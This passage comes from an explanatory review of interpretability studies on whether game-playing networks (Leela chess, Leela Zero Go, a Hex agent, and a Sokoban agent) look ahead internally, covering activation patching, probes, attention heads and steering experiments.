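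The average over all 22,500 puzzles follows the same order. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log-odds by the 1.88 mentioned earlier. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the edited square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because it sets the effect of one square, chosen in advance, against the largest of 61.

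Still, a change in the odds is a weaker result than a change in the move. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives an example from the 270-million-parameter chess network that Lomasov and colleagues also studied. A probe found a direction in the activations for absolute pins, where a piece cannot move because it shields its king. Interventions along this direction changed the network's value prediction much more often than its recommended move. A placebo direction, which represented only whether a king stood in line with a bishop, rook or queen, had an even larger effect at the same strength.

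The 61 other squares in Jenner and colleagues' experiment are a good control for location, but their main measure is also a change in odds. A move that started at 90% probability would still be Leela's first choice after the average reduction in odds in layer 10.

### How the third move reaches the first

If information about the third move affects the first, something must carry it between their squares. In a transformer, attention heads do this. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers.

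Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's. When they set only this weight to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

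The timing also fits, since the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12. But this one weight has a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

A second experiment with heads tested whether the network works out what the third move would achieve. Leela has heads whose weights follow the movement of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting examples. If the third move would bring a rook to a square, they blocked information flowing out of that square in the rook heads. They kept only the connection to the square the rook comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself.

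The test used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. In 60% of them, the cut lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. The same cut in heads for other pieces had little effect, as did a cut at a random square.

This is probably the best evidence in the study that Leela does more than mark certain squares as important. The rook has not yet reached the square, but the connections that matter are those a rook would have from there. Rook heads presumably do many other things, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have found the full algorithm.

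They also repeated the interventions using the network's estimated chance of winning in place of its move probabilities. The results were similar, which is unsurprising because the two outputs share layers.

### Reading the third move with a probe

To check whether the activations specify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on the way L12H12 computes its weights. Let t₁ be the target square of the first move and h_y the activations at square y. The probe gives every square a score,

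score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_{t₁}) + c,

and converts the scores into probabilities for the target of the third move. Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. Each matrix reduces the 768 activations at a square to 32 numbers, so the score measures how well the two squares match. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

The first probe, applied after layer 12, found the right target square for the third move in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the trained network's computation makes the third move much easier to find.

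The random copy is a fairly lenient baseline, though. A trained network also computes which pieces attack which squares, and a probe might combine such facts into a good guess. This probe also has about 49,000 weights in its two matrices, compared with 160 in the smallest of Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probes. A probe that received the board, the first move and a list of attacked squares would show how much of the 92% comes from look-ahead.

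### Sacrifices and longer lines

The filters raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move from 47% in the original 900,000 to 83%. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. When Jenner and colleagues analysed the remaining 17% separately, most of the effects were weaker but had the same form. The exception was L12H12, where removing the weight from the third move's square to the first's had less effect than removing all its other weights. The route from the third move to the first may therefore be mostly a mechanism for sacrifices.

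Cruz sorted puzzles by the target squares of their first three moves, numbering each new square in order. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares, and in a 122 puzzle, the third move captures the piece that has just moved. Patching the third move's square had the largest effect in 112 puzzles, followed by 123 and then 122 puzzles. L12H12 was important in 112 puzzles, but no single head stood out in the other two groups.

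Longer lines gave similar results. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most groups of five-move puzzles. The effect was strong in the 11223 group, where the opponent captures twice before the fifth move, but barely visible in the 11233 group, where the fifth move captures the piece that has just moved. The last three moves in these groups have the same form as 112 and 122 puzzles, respectively.

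The seventh move had a small effect that varied between groups of puzzles. In one group of seven-move puzzles, a probe predicted the move's target square only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. Cruz's claim that the model can process information "up to seven moves ahead" therefore extends to the limit of what these methods can detect.

According to Cruz, Leela uses the same mechanisms at different distances. L12H12 can carry information back from the fifth or seventh move as well as the third, and which move takes priority depends on the pattern of squares. If Leela had only memorised whole combinations, there would be no obvious reason for it to process moves 3 to 5 like moves 1 to 3.

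The 12334 and 12344 groups do not follow this regularity, and the seventh-move results fit it only loosely. Other heads also take over in some cases. For example, L12H12 is more active when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 when it doesn't.

Surprisingly, the opponent's moves seem to matter little. A player can't work out the third move without assuming something about the second, but patching a separate second- or fourth-move square did not have a large direct effect in any group. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious, which is plausible because they selected for obvious replies. They also point out that removing the opponent's best reply would not make the player's first move worse, so the odds of that move need not fall.

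Cruz found that probes could predict the opponent's moves quite accurately, although the fourth move was harder to predict than the fifth. The network evidently has some information about the opponent's replies. But if it followed a line one move at a time, we might expect those replies to have a clearer effect than they do.

### Two lines from one position

The experiments so far concern look-ahead along one line of moves. To test whether Leela also looks ahead along alternative lines, Cruz searched 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles for positions where Leela did not clearly favor either of two first moves, and found 609.

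The selection rules required Leela to give each first move at least 30% probability, and at least 70% to the expected second and third moves in each line. One line had to be the principal variation. That line had to be three moves long and could not end in checkmate, because Leela seems to handle checkmates differently. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, so that an intervention on one line's later move wouldn't directly affect the other three squares. Finally, Cruz chose edits that made Leela much less likely to play either first move.

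For the two lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's first move raised the odds of A's first move, as expected. More interestingly, spoiling the later part of B by patching the target square of its third move often raised the odds of A's first move too, and the same was true with the lines reversed.

This is the closest result in chess to a comparison of plans at a branch point. Both lines start from the current position, before either player has moved, so the network's activations at the fork are identical and their difference is zero. But Leela has separate activations for each square, so the later moves of the two lines can be compared at different squares within the same run. Cruz can replace the activations at one of these squares with activations from an edited board and measure the effect on both first moves.

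However, the effects are small, and so are the groups of puzzles. Cruz plots results for four groups, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the example in the main text comes from the group of 71. Leela also noticeably preferred one of the first moves in half to two thirds of the puzzles, which may have limited the effects.

The measure makes the result harder to interpret as well. Suppose that only A and B have a serious chance, and that the network gives their first moves the scores z_A and z_B before converting them into probabilities. Then

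log-odds of A = ln(p_A / p_B) = z_A − z_B.

If a patch on B's third-move square lowers z_B by 1, the log-odds of A rise by 1, even though A's own score has not changed. The experiment is evidence that B's later move supports B's first move, but it can't show whether the two lines affect each other before the final stage. To show that, Cruz would have to report the effect on each score separately.

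The lines seem to stay mostly separate. In these puzzles, attention head L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with little crossing between lines.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation in BT4, a newer and larger Leela network. The paper describes the network's computations in terms of sparse features, each active on only a few squares, and identifies the 100 features with the most influence on each of its two top-ranked moves. On average, the two sets shared only about 13 features. In positions where one move was clearly ranked first, switching off one feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by only 2%.

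Scoring moves separately is compatible with planning, since a conventional planning program can also evaluate each option on its own and then choose the one with the highest score. It is harder to tell whether Leela's scores come from following each line to its consequences. Lin and colleagues' separate features don't settle this, because many of them describe the current board, including which squares a bishop can reach.

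Information about the current board might also explain part of Cruz's result. In a fork, the first move attacks the king and queen together, the king steps away, and the third move captures the queen. The queen's square is the target of the third move, but a network applying a rule of thumb about forks would also need information from that square. Cruz excluded checkmates, so many of the 609 puzzles probably end by winning material in a similar way. It would help to separate third moves that land on an empty square from those that capture a piece already standing there. An effect on the empty squares would be much harder to explain by a rule about what is currently under attack.

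### Could it be pattern matching?

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A single learned pattern can cover several moves. The knight sacrifice, for example, might match a pattern in which a knight can reach g6, a pawn must take it, and a rook can reach the open file. A network that used this pattern would need information from both g6 and h4, so it could pass the patching test without working through the moves in order.

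Such a network could still count as looking ahead. The template is an alternative explanation to the stronger claim that the network works out the future line of moves as it decides.

The piece-movement heads and the reuse of mechanisms at different distances suggest that the network partly constructs combinations, since a network with one fixed template for each combination would need neither. But templates could also have smaller, reusable parts, and a chain of short patterns may be hard to distinguish from a short calculation.

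One way to separate the two is to use positions unlike those in training. Cruz wanted puzzles where two different first moves both force checkmate on the third move, with a sacrifice in each line. None of the four million Lichess puzzles fitted, so Cruz built some by hand. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. In one such position, L12H12 still gave most of its weight to the squares of the two mating lines, though weakly.

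A general procedure for following moves should handle an unfamiliar arrangement of short mates, so the failures are some evidence that the network relies on patterns. But there were only a few positions, and a limited form of look-ahead could also fail in them.

Testing a model on edited boards can rule out the simplest kind of memorisation. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, 2026) trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. When they changed one piece so that a different move became best, the basic model found the new move 39.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for copying the move from the most similar training position.

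In one puzzle, the model chose a rook sacrifice that forces mate in three turns. Its confidence in that move depended on the queen that would give the final checks and on the pieces that covered the king's escape squares, so the model was doing more than recalling similar boards. But a pattern for that mating attack would include the same pieces, so recognizing the pattern could also explain the result.

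If a network used more of its layers to calculate longer lines, the depth of its computation might indicate how far ahead it looks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. Litman switched off each attention head in turn and calculated the average layer of the heads that affected a move, weighted by the size of their effects. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved deeper for every type of move.

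However, the shift was no larger for longer mates. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was much larger, at 0.51 layers, for knight forks on the king and queen, and a fork is a standard example of a pattern players can recognise by shape.

These results don't support the idea that stronger play in Maia-3 comes from calculating further through the layers. They are weak evidence about Leela, though, because Maia-3 learned to copy humans and Litman measured where the computation happened, not what it represented.

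Neither Litman nor Lin and colleagues repeated the full set of look-ahead tests on their networks. Lin and colleagues present one position in which BT4 shows the effect that Jenner and colleagues reported. They also measured BT4's accuracy without search, which fell from 99.6% on mate-in-one puzzles to 89.0% on mate in three and 70.7% on mate in five. Either limited look-ahead or a store of patterns with fewer long combinations would produce this decline. Testing BT4 on thousands of edited pairs, as Jenner and colleagues did with the older network, would at least show whether the third-move effect holds in a stronger network.

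## Why does a chess network sometimes see the winning line and play another move?

Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles where Leela, a chess network, ranks the winning move first in an intermediate layer but not in its output. They conclude that Leela works out the winning line and then overrides it with a preference for safe play.

In one of their examples, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force mate on the next move. Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It gives this capture a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13, and 5.8% in the output. The most probable move in the output is a queen retreat to c8, which loses.

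### A move preference at every layer

The policy head, the final stage that turns activations into move probabilities, normally receives only the last layer's activations. The logit lens applies it to earlier layers' activations. To get a full set of move probabilities from Leela after a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues zero out everything that later layers would add. They keep the rescaling that those layers apply, because the policy head normally receives rescaled activations.

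This version of the lens needs no training. Some alternatives train a decoder to reproduce the network's final output from each layer, which would tend to hide the disagreements the study is about.

Training never required an early layer to work directly with the policy head, so the move preferences read from that layer could be meaningless. To check, Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between the readouts. The rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, while the complete network reached 2,268. The early preferences are crude but recognisable as chess. In one puzzle, captures rank highest in the first few layers, followed by a losing queen check at layers 9 and 10, a rook move at layer 12, and finally a winning knight sacrifice.

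A forgotten puzzle is one that Leela solves at some intermediate layer but not in its output. In the first version of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek presented forgotten puzzles as evidence that the network does not refine its choice smoothly. In the November 2026 version, they try to explain why the solutions are lost.

Leela solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Judging from the study's figures, about 450 of the 1,140 failures are forgotten puzzles. For the look-ahead tests, the researchers searched a much larger collection with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and found 8,648 forgotten and 23,601 solved puzzles. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves were on the board, so Leela can finish these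 combinations if someone else starts them.

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3% of these puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

Counting a puzzle as solved if any intermediate layer picks the winning move is generous, because it gives Leela more than a dozen chances. Early layers also favour captures, and 77.9% of the winning moves in the forgotten set are captures. In the queen example, the capture on f1 already has 46% after layer 0, which is probably too early for the network to have worked out the mate. A correct move at an intermediate layer is therefore not enough to show look-ahead.

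### Does Leela still represent the winning line?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main look-ahead tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. The network usually still gives the winning move some probability, so an intervention can lower that probability.

In the patching test, the target square of the third move had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, as it does in solved puzzles. Cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square in attention head L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the queen example, it reduced the capture's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

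Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may be because the third move is harder to guess there.

These results show that information about the winning line is present and affects the output. To test whether look-ahead also produced the intermediate solution, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the winning move still led after layer 13. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections did so in 9.8%. Cutting both the single connection and the corresponding one in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

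These figures are lower bounds because information can travel by other routes. Given these figures, look-ahead probably produced many of the lost solutions. For the rest, the correct move may have come from look-ahead by another route or from a rule of thumb, such as favoring captures.

### A late shift towards safety

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still leads after the last layer's attention step. It therefore usually loses its lead in the next step, where the network processes each square separately.

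To see what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. The formulas give scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. If move m changes the score for concept c by Δcₘ, and layer ℓ gives the move probability π_ℓ(m), the layer's preference for the concept is

Δc_ℓ = Σₘ π_ℓ(m) · Δcₘ.

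If a layer splits its probability evenly between two moves, one that adds 20 points to the player's king safety and one that subtracts 10, its preference for king safety is +5. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

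This shift coincides with the loss of the winning moves but may not cause it, so the researchers used steering to test whether it does. They calculated which direction in the activations makes the final policy give more weight to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in the opposite direction after layer 13. On the general set, the share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but missed 129 it had previously solved.

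The same setting recovered 71.7% of the larger forgotten set, excluding a few puzzles that the two sets share. Leela already fails every puzzle in the forgotten set, so that figure can't include any regressions. The general set is a better measure of the overall effect.

Steering may also help simply by pushing Leela towards captures, checks and sacrifices. The solution starts with one of these in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so almost any push towards them might raise the score. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the failed puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer before, so steering must do more than restore solutions that a late layer had suppressed.

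Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing 31 Stockfish concepts. Concepts that distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves more sharply tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety-related concepts recovered clearly more than this correlation predicts. A general push towards aggression would also often promote the wrong capture or check, since a position usually offers several.

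Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence of a late override. Steering the network towards exposing the enemy king raised the share of puzzles solved to 92.1%. In the forgotten puzzles this recovered, the odds of the winning move stayed close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the improvement came in the last layer. The steering seems to have weakened the override more than it strengthened the solution.

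It is still unclear what the last layer computes. Stockfish's concepts are human approximations that score a position one move ahead, and Leela may represent safety quite differently. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the interventions on only one.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network BT4. White has a mate in one, but BT4 gives it only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They trace this to features that give too much weight to defensive concerns around White's pawn on g2. This explanation is more specific than a general preference for safety, but it is based on a single position.

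### Would training have rewarded the safe move?

Training fits Leela's policy to the results of a search rather than to puzzle solutions. For each position in its training games, the target is the share of the search's visits that each move receives. If the search also favoured the quiet moves in forgotten puzzles, Leela's preference for them would be consistent with its training target.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the training search on the puzzles with its original settings. In the forgotten set, the winning move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The training target would have favoured the solution, so the error lies in the network. These exact positions probably never occurred in training, and a preference for safety may have helped Leela in the positions that did.

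The last layer usually helps. After layer 13, the winning move is Leela's first choice in only 76.7% of the solved puzzles, and the last layer corrects the rest. Layer 13 is closer to the training target than the output is in only 7.3% of solved puzzles, compared with 77.5% of forgotten ones, but the researchers chose the forgotten puzzles because the output is wrong.

### The position before and after the winning move

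The study also includes a very short branch pair. From each forgotten puzzle, the researchers play the winning move and, separately, the move Leela chose. They run the network on both positions and compare the estimates from its value head, which predicts a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the estimated chance of winning is higher after the winning move. In the queen example, it is 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

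The value head gives these estimates after the branch point, when the board already reflects the first move, so they aren't evidence that Leela had identified the winning move before playing another. At the puzzle position itself, the value head's average estimate of winning is only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the winning move. In the queen example, the estimate before the move is 1.4%. These low estimates are consistent with the policy head's preference for another move.

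Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimates with the Bellman equation, which relates a position's value to the values of the positions that can follow:

V(s) = Σₘ π(m | s) · V(s → m).

Here V(s → m) is the value of the position after move m, for the player who made the move. With Leela's own move probabilities on the right-hand side, the average chance of winning came to 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value head's estimate is about what one would expect if Leela chose its moves without search.

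That makes the two heads consistent, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. The value head learned from games played with search, and search finds the winning move in nearly all of these puzzles. An accurate estimate of winning such games would be much higher than 21.6%, so the value head seems to miss the win too, possibly because it reads the same last layer in which most of the solutions disappear. Applying the logit lens to the value head could test this. If its estimate of winning were high after layer 13 and then fell, that would support the idea that Leela had represented the win and then lost that information.

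### Played moves as labels

A researcher comparing activations along two lines has to decide which line the network planned, and the obvious choice, the line it played, can mislabel the plan. In the queen example, the retreat would be labeled as the plan and the mating line as the rejected alternative, even though Leela represents the mating line and that representation affects its output. A probe trained on such labels would learn from wrong examples, and a probe that correctly detected the mating line would be marked wrong.

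Failures can be misread too, because a losing move does not show that the network failed to look ahead. A study that treats every unsolved puzzle as a case without look-ahead will mislabel some of them. Luo and colleagues found something similar in language-model agents, which often choose the worse of two actions when a probe of their activations picks the better one.

A planner is supposed to consider lines that it doesn't play, so an unplayed line in the activations is not strange. But behaviour shows only which move the network chose, not which lines it considered or why it rejected the others.

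Labels from an outside source, such as the principal variation, don't depend on the network's behaviour, but they identify the best line, which may not be the line the network followed. Sandmann and colleagues gave their probe the square of the winning first move and trained it to predict the winning continuation. Its 79% accuracy shows that this continuation can be read from the activations, but doesn't rule out that Leela also represents what would follow the quiet move it played.

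A fuller comparison would run the patching and probing tests on both lines from each forgotten puzzle. If the later moves of the quiet line also affected the output, Leela may have compared two continuations and chosen the wrong one. If only the winning line's later moves affected it, the preference for the quiet move would look more like a habit.

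## Do Go networks read forced sequences ahead?

Jenner and colleagues needed a program to find small edits that change the best line in a chess position. Such edits are easy to find in Go ladders, which are long forced chases whose outcome one distant stone can reverse. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) used ladders to study whether the network in Leela Zero, an open-source Go program (not the Leela of the chess studies), searches internally. Du concluded that the network probably judges ladders by simple rules.

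### How a ladder works

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one.

Suppose White has a stone on d4, and Black has stones on c4, d3 and e3. Black plays d5, which leaves the white stone with one liberty, on e4. White extends to e4 and now has two liberties, f4 and e5. Black plays f4, White extends to e5, Black plays e6, and White extends to f5. White is now in the same situation as after e4, but one point up and one point to the right. The zigzag continues until White reaches the edge of the board and Black captures the whole chain.

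If there is also a white stone on h8, White's seventh reply, on h7, connects to it, and the group then has three liberties. A single Black move can no longer threaten to capture the group, so White escapes. Players call the stone on h8 a ladder breaker. Boards with and without it form a natural edited pair, since the stones around d4 are the same but d5 works on only one board.

A network that only matches shapes near d4 would rate d5 the same on both boards. A network that reads the ladder (the Go term for working out a sequence in advance) would rate d5 lower when White has the stone on h8. But a network with the rule "avoid ladders that run towards a white stone" would also rate d5 lower, so a lower rating alone would not show that the network reads ahead.

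A third board could help distinguish reading ahead from following this rule. If Black also has a stone on f6, White runs into it at f5, and Black captures the group long before it gets near h8. A network following the rule would still avoid d5, but one that read the chase ahead would play it.

### Networks that receive the answer

Some Go programs, including the very strong open-source program KataGo, work out ladders with ordinary code and give the result to the network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo's network input marks every move that would catch the opponent in a ladder, as well as the stones that a ladder could capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago. A correct ladder judgment from KataGo is therefore no evidence that its network read the ladder. Wu also trained the network to predict the opponent's next move, so finding that move in its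 activations would be unsurprising.

Leela Zero's input contains only the positions of both players' stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. Du chose it over KataGo partly for this reason.

Networks without the extra input tend to play ladders poorly. An early version of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Yet Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that the system learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. In their 100 test scenarios, it still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 search steps per move instead of 1,600. A network that could reliably follow a forced chase without search should not need so much of it.

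The architecture may be part of the problem. These networks are convolutional, so each step updates a point using only the points right next to it, and information about a distant stone spreads slowly. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced some of the convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, where any point can receive information directly from any other. Accuracy at recognising ladders in human games rose from 59% to 80%. Transformer blocks make it easier for a network to detect a breaker, but a network can detect one without following the chase.

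### A marker for ladder breakers

Du generated 50 pairs of boards, each with Black to move and a ladder to continue. Only one board in each pair had a breaker. With the search switched off, Leela Zero typically gave the ladder move a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the network distinguishes the two cases.

The version Du studied has 40 layers with 256 channels each. A channel is a sheet of 361 numbers, one for each point on the board. Du copied activations from the run with a breaker into the run without one, and measured how much of the difference this reproduced:

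effect = (ln p_patched − ln p_clear) / (ln p_breaker − ln p_clear).

Here p_clear and p_breaker are the probabilities of the ladder move on the two boards without the patch, and p_patched is its probability after the patch. An effect of 100% means that the network gives the ladder move the same probability as if the breaker were there.

Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which lowered the typical probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Channel 244 had the next largest effect, 15.7%, which lowered the probability only to about 27%.

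Du inferred that Leela Zero uses simple heuristics, largely because the judgement forms so early. Information can travel at most two points per layer, so in one of Du's examples it needs at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder move. Channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards by the fifth layer, which leaves few layers for calculating the chase move by move.

The timing alone isn't decisive, because a network could pass a signal straight along the diagonal without computing the individual moves. But the patching result supports Du's conclusion. The patched run used a board without a breaker, and Leela Zero has other channels that track where the stones are. If the later layers computed the chase from those positions, they should have restored the ladder move, since the path was clear. Instead, the output mostly followed channel 118.

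Channel 118 also doesn't seem to depend on a ladder being present. In one example, Du moved a black stone so that the ladder disappeared. The move probabilities changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly identical. The channel probably detects a white stone in a certain direction, whether or not Black is chasing anything towards it. Some other part of the network must recognise the ladder, and Du did not trace that part.

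Du also noticed a few channels that seemed, in plots, to play out the ladder, but testing showed that they had no causal role in the network's judgement. Someone relying on the plots alone could easily have reported an internal search.

The study covers a narrow set of positions. All its ladders ran from the upper right to the lower left, although two other researchers found similar early channels for the other three directions. Du used only two starting lengths, because Leela Zero was much worse at judging ladders that started shorter or longer. Du attributes this to the training games, where long ladders are rare because players seldom play them out. The weaker performance on long ladders also suggests pattern matching, because a chase that is already further along should be no harder to follow.

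Distance is another limit, because after five layers a point can have received information from only about ten points away. A ladder that crosses the whole board can depend on a stone up to 18 points away, and information from that far takes at least nine layers to arrive. If Leela Zero can judge such ladders at all, it must do so later in the network, where Du's result for channel 118 doesn't apply.

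It is also unclear how the channel forms. Du identified 154 layer-channel combinations that contribute to it, but together they reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect.

A Go-network developer who commented on Du's post said that in some positions, Leela Zero can't tell whether a large group has only one liberty left. The commenter took this as a sign that such networks learn many overlapping heuristics instead of a general method. A network that miscounts liberties on the current board would have trouble reliably following a long capture.

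### What probes find in Go networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, trained linear probes on two Go networks, ELF OpenGo and a weaker network that imitates human players. Neither network receives ladder outcomes as input, although the weaker one receives liberty counts.

The probes predicted four patterns on the board, including ladders, and whether a human reviewer's comment on the position contained certain Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes for the board patterns averaged 0.96 on the weaker network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo. Ladders were the hardest of the four to predict.

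Even a perfect score for ladders would not have shown that the networks read them ahead, because the ladder label depended only on the local shape, not on the ladder's outcome. Tomlin and colleagues gave a point this label if it was a group's only liberty and a stone there would leave the group with exactly two. In the example above, e4 gets the label after Black plays d5, with or without a white stone on h8.

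One of the terms was "reading" itself. Probes predicted when reviewers would use it with a score of 0.72 on the weaker network and 0.70 on ELF OpenGo. Reviewers presumably mention reading more often in complicated fights, and a probe can learn to recognise such positions even if the network does no reading. The probes did no better on ELF OpenGo even though it is a much stronger network, which fits this explanation.

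*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) looks for combinations of stones that influence KataGo's estimate of who is winning. These combinations also describe the current board rather than future moves.

### Encoding and using concepts in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether an AlphaZero agent encodes known Hex concepts and whether it can use them. Each concept is a pattern of cells, such as the "bridge", in which a player's two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of those cells, the player connects through the other.

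For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards, each containing either the concept's pattern or the same pieces scattered. They trained probes on the agent's activations, then trained a second set on boards whose cells they had scrambled in a consistent way. They counted a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network encodes the concept only if it was higher than the accuracy on the scrambled boards.

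A concept counted as short-term if completing the pattern would win the game, and as long-term if the player would still need further connections. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers.

To test whether the agent used each concept, the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which it had to respond correctly or lose. In the bridge test, White takes one of the two cells and Black must take the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It was worse at avoiding "dead" cells, which can't affect the result, and played them in about a quarter of the tests. It may recognise these cells but play them anyway, since its training does not reward winning sooner.

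Together, the two tests show that the agent both encodes the concepts and plays the moves they call for, which is more than probes alone could show. But Lovering and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they acknowledge they haven't shown that failing to recognise a concept leads to mistakes in using it.

The tests also require little foresight. "Short-term" and "long-term" describe how the pattern connects to the edges of the current board, not how far ahead the network looks. In the bridge test, White has already taken the first cell, so a local rule is enough to find the reply.

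Hex also has ladders, where a piece further along the path can let the attacker break through. Boards with and without this piece would be an edited pair much like Du's, but Lovering and colleagues instead compared intact patterns with scattered pieces. Their probes also detected ladder patterns easily on the scrambled boards, so the comparison revealed little about ladders in particular.

The agent's search began to pass the tests earlier in training than the network alone did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them. A network could learn the right move for a pattern this way without learning to work out the moves that follow.

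### Why the chess evidence is stronger

The Go evidence for look-ahead is much weaker than the chess evidence, partly because Du tested far fewer positions. The chess studies also found a later move in the network's activations and showed that disturbing this information affected the first move. None of these Go studies does this for the moves within a ladder. Du patched channels across the whole board, which can't show whether the points where White would play are especially important.

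Patching those points separately would also be less informative in a convolutional network. Information from h8 has to pass through the points in between to reach the start of the ladder, and its shortest route runs along the same diagonal as the chase. Patches there could have an effect even if the network represented no future moves. Attention heads in the chess network can skip the squares in between, so an unusually large effect at one square is stronger evidence that the network represents future moves. Ju and colleagues' network might be a better subject for this test than Leela Zero because it contains some transformer blocks.

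There also seems to be no Go study that compares activations along a search's chosen lines with those along its rejected lines, although AlphaZero-style Go programs produce the search trees that Schut and colleagues' method needs.

Du's result is some evidence against look-ahead, but only for simple ladders. These are unusually easy to judge by a rule, because checking the diagonal for a stone usually gives the right answer. Close fights where both sides have several plausible moves have no such shortcut, so they would be a fairer test of whether a Go network can read ahead.

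## Does a Sokoban agent choose its route by an internal plan?

The chess studies found a few later moves in a network's activations, and the study of Go ladders found what looks like a rule of thumb. In the puzzle game Sokoban, Bush and colleagues decoded whole routes from an agent's activations. When they edited a route, the agent usually followed the edited version. Other researchers have since worked out much of how a similar agent builds its routes.

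A Sokoban agent moves around an 8 by 8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by walking into it, but it can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is therefore permanently stuck, and unless that corner has a target, the agent can no longer solve the level. Some mistakes earn a reward at first. The agent gets a point for every box it puts on a target, but a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor may cut the agent off from everything behind it.

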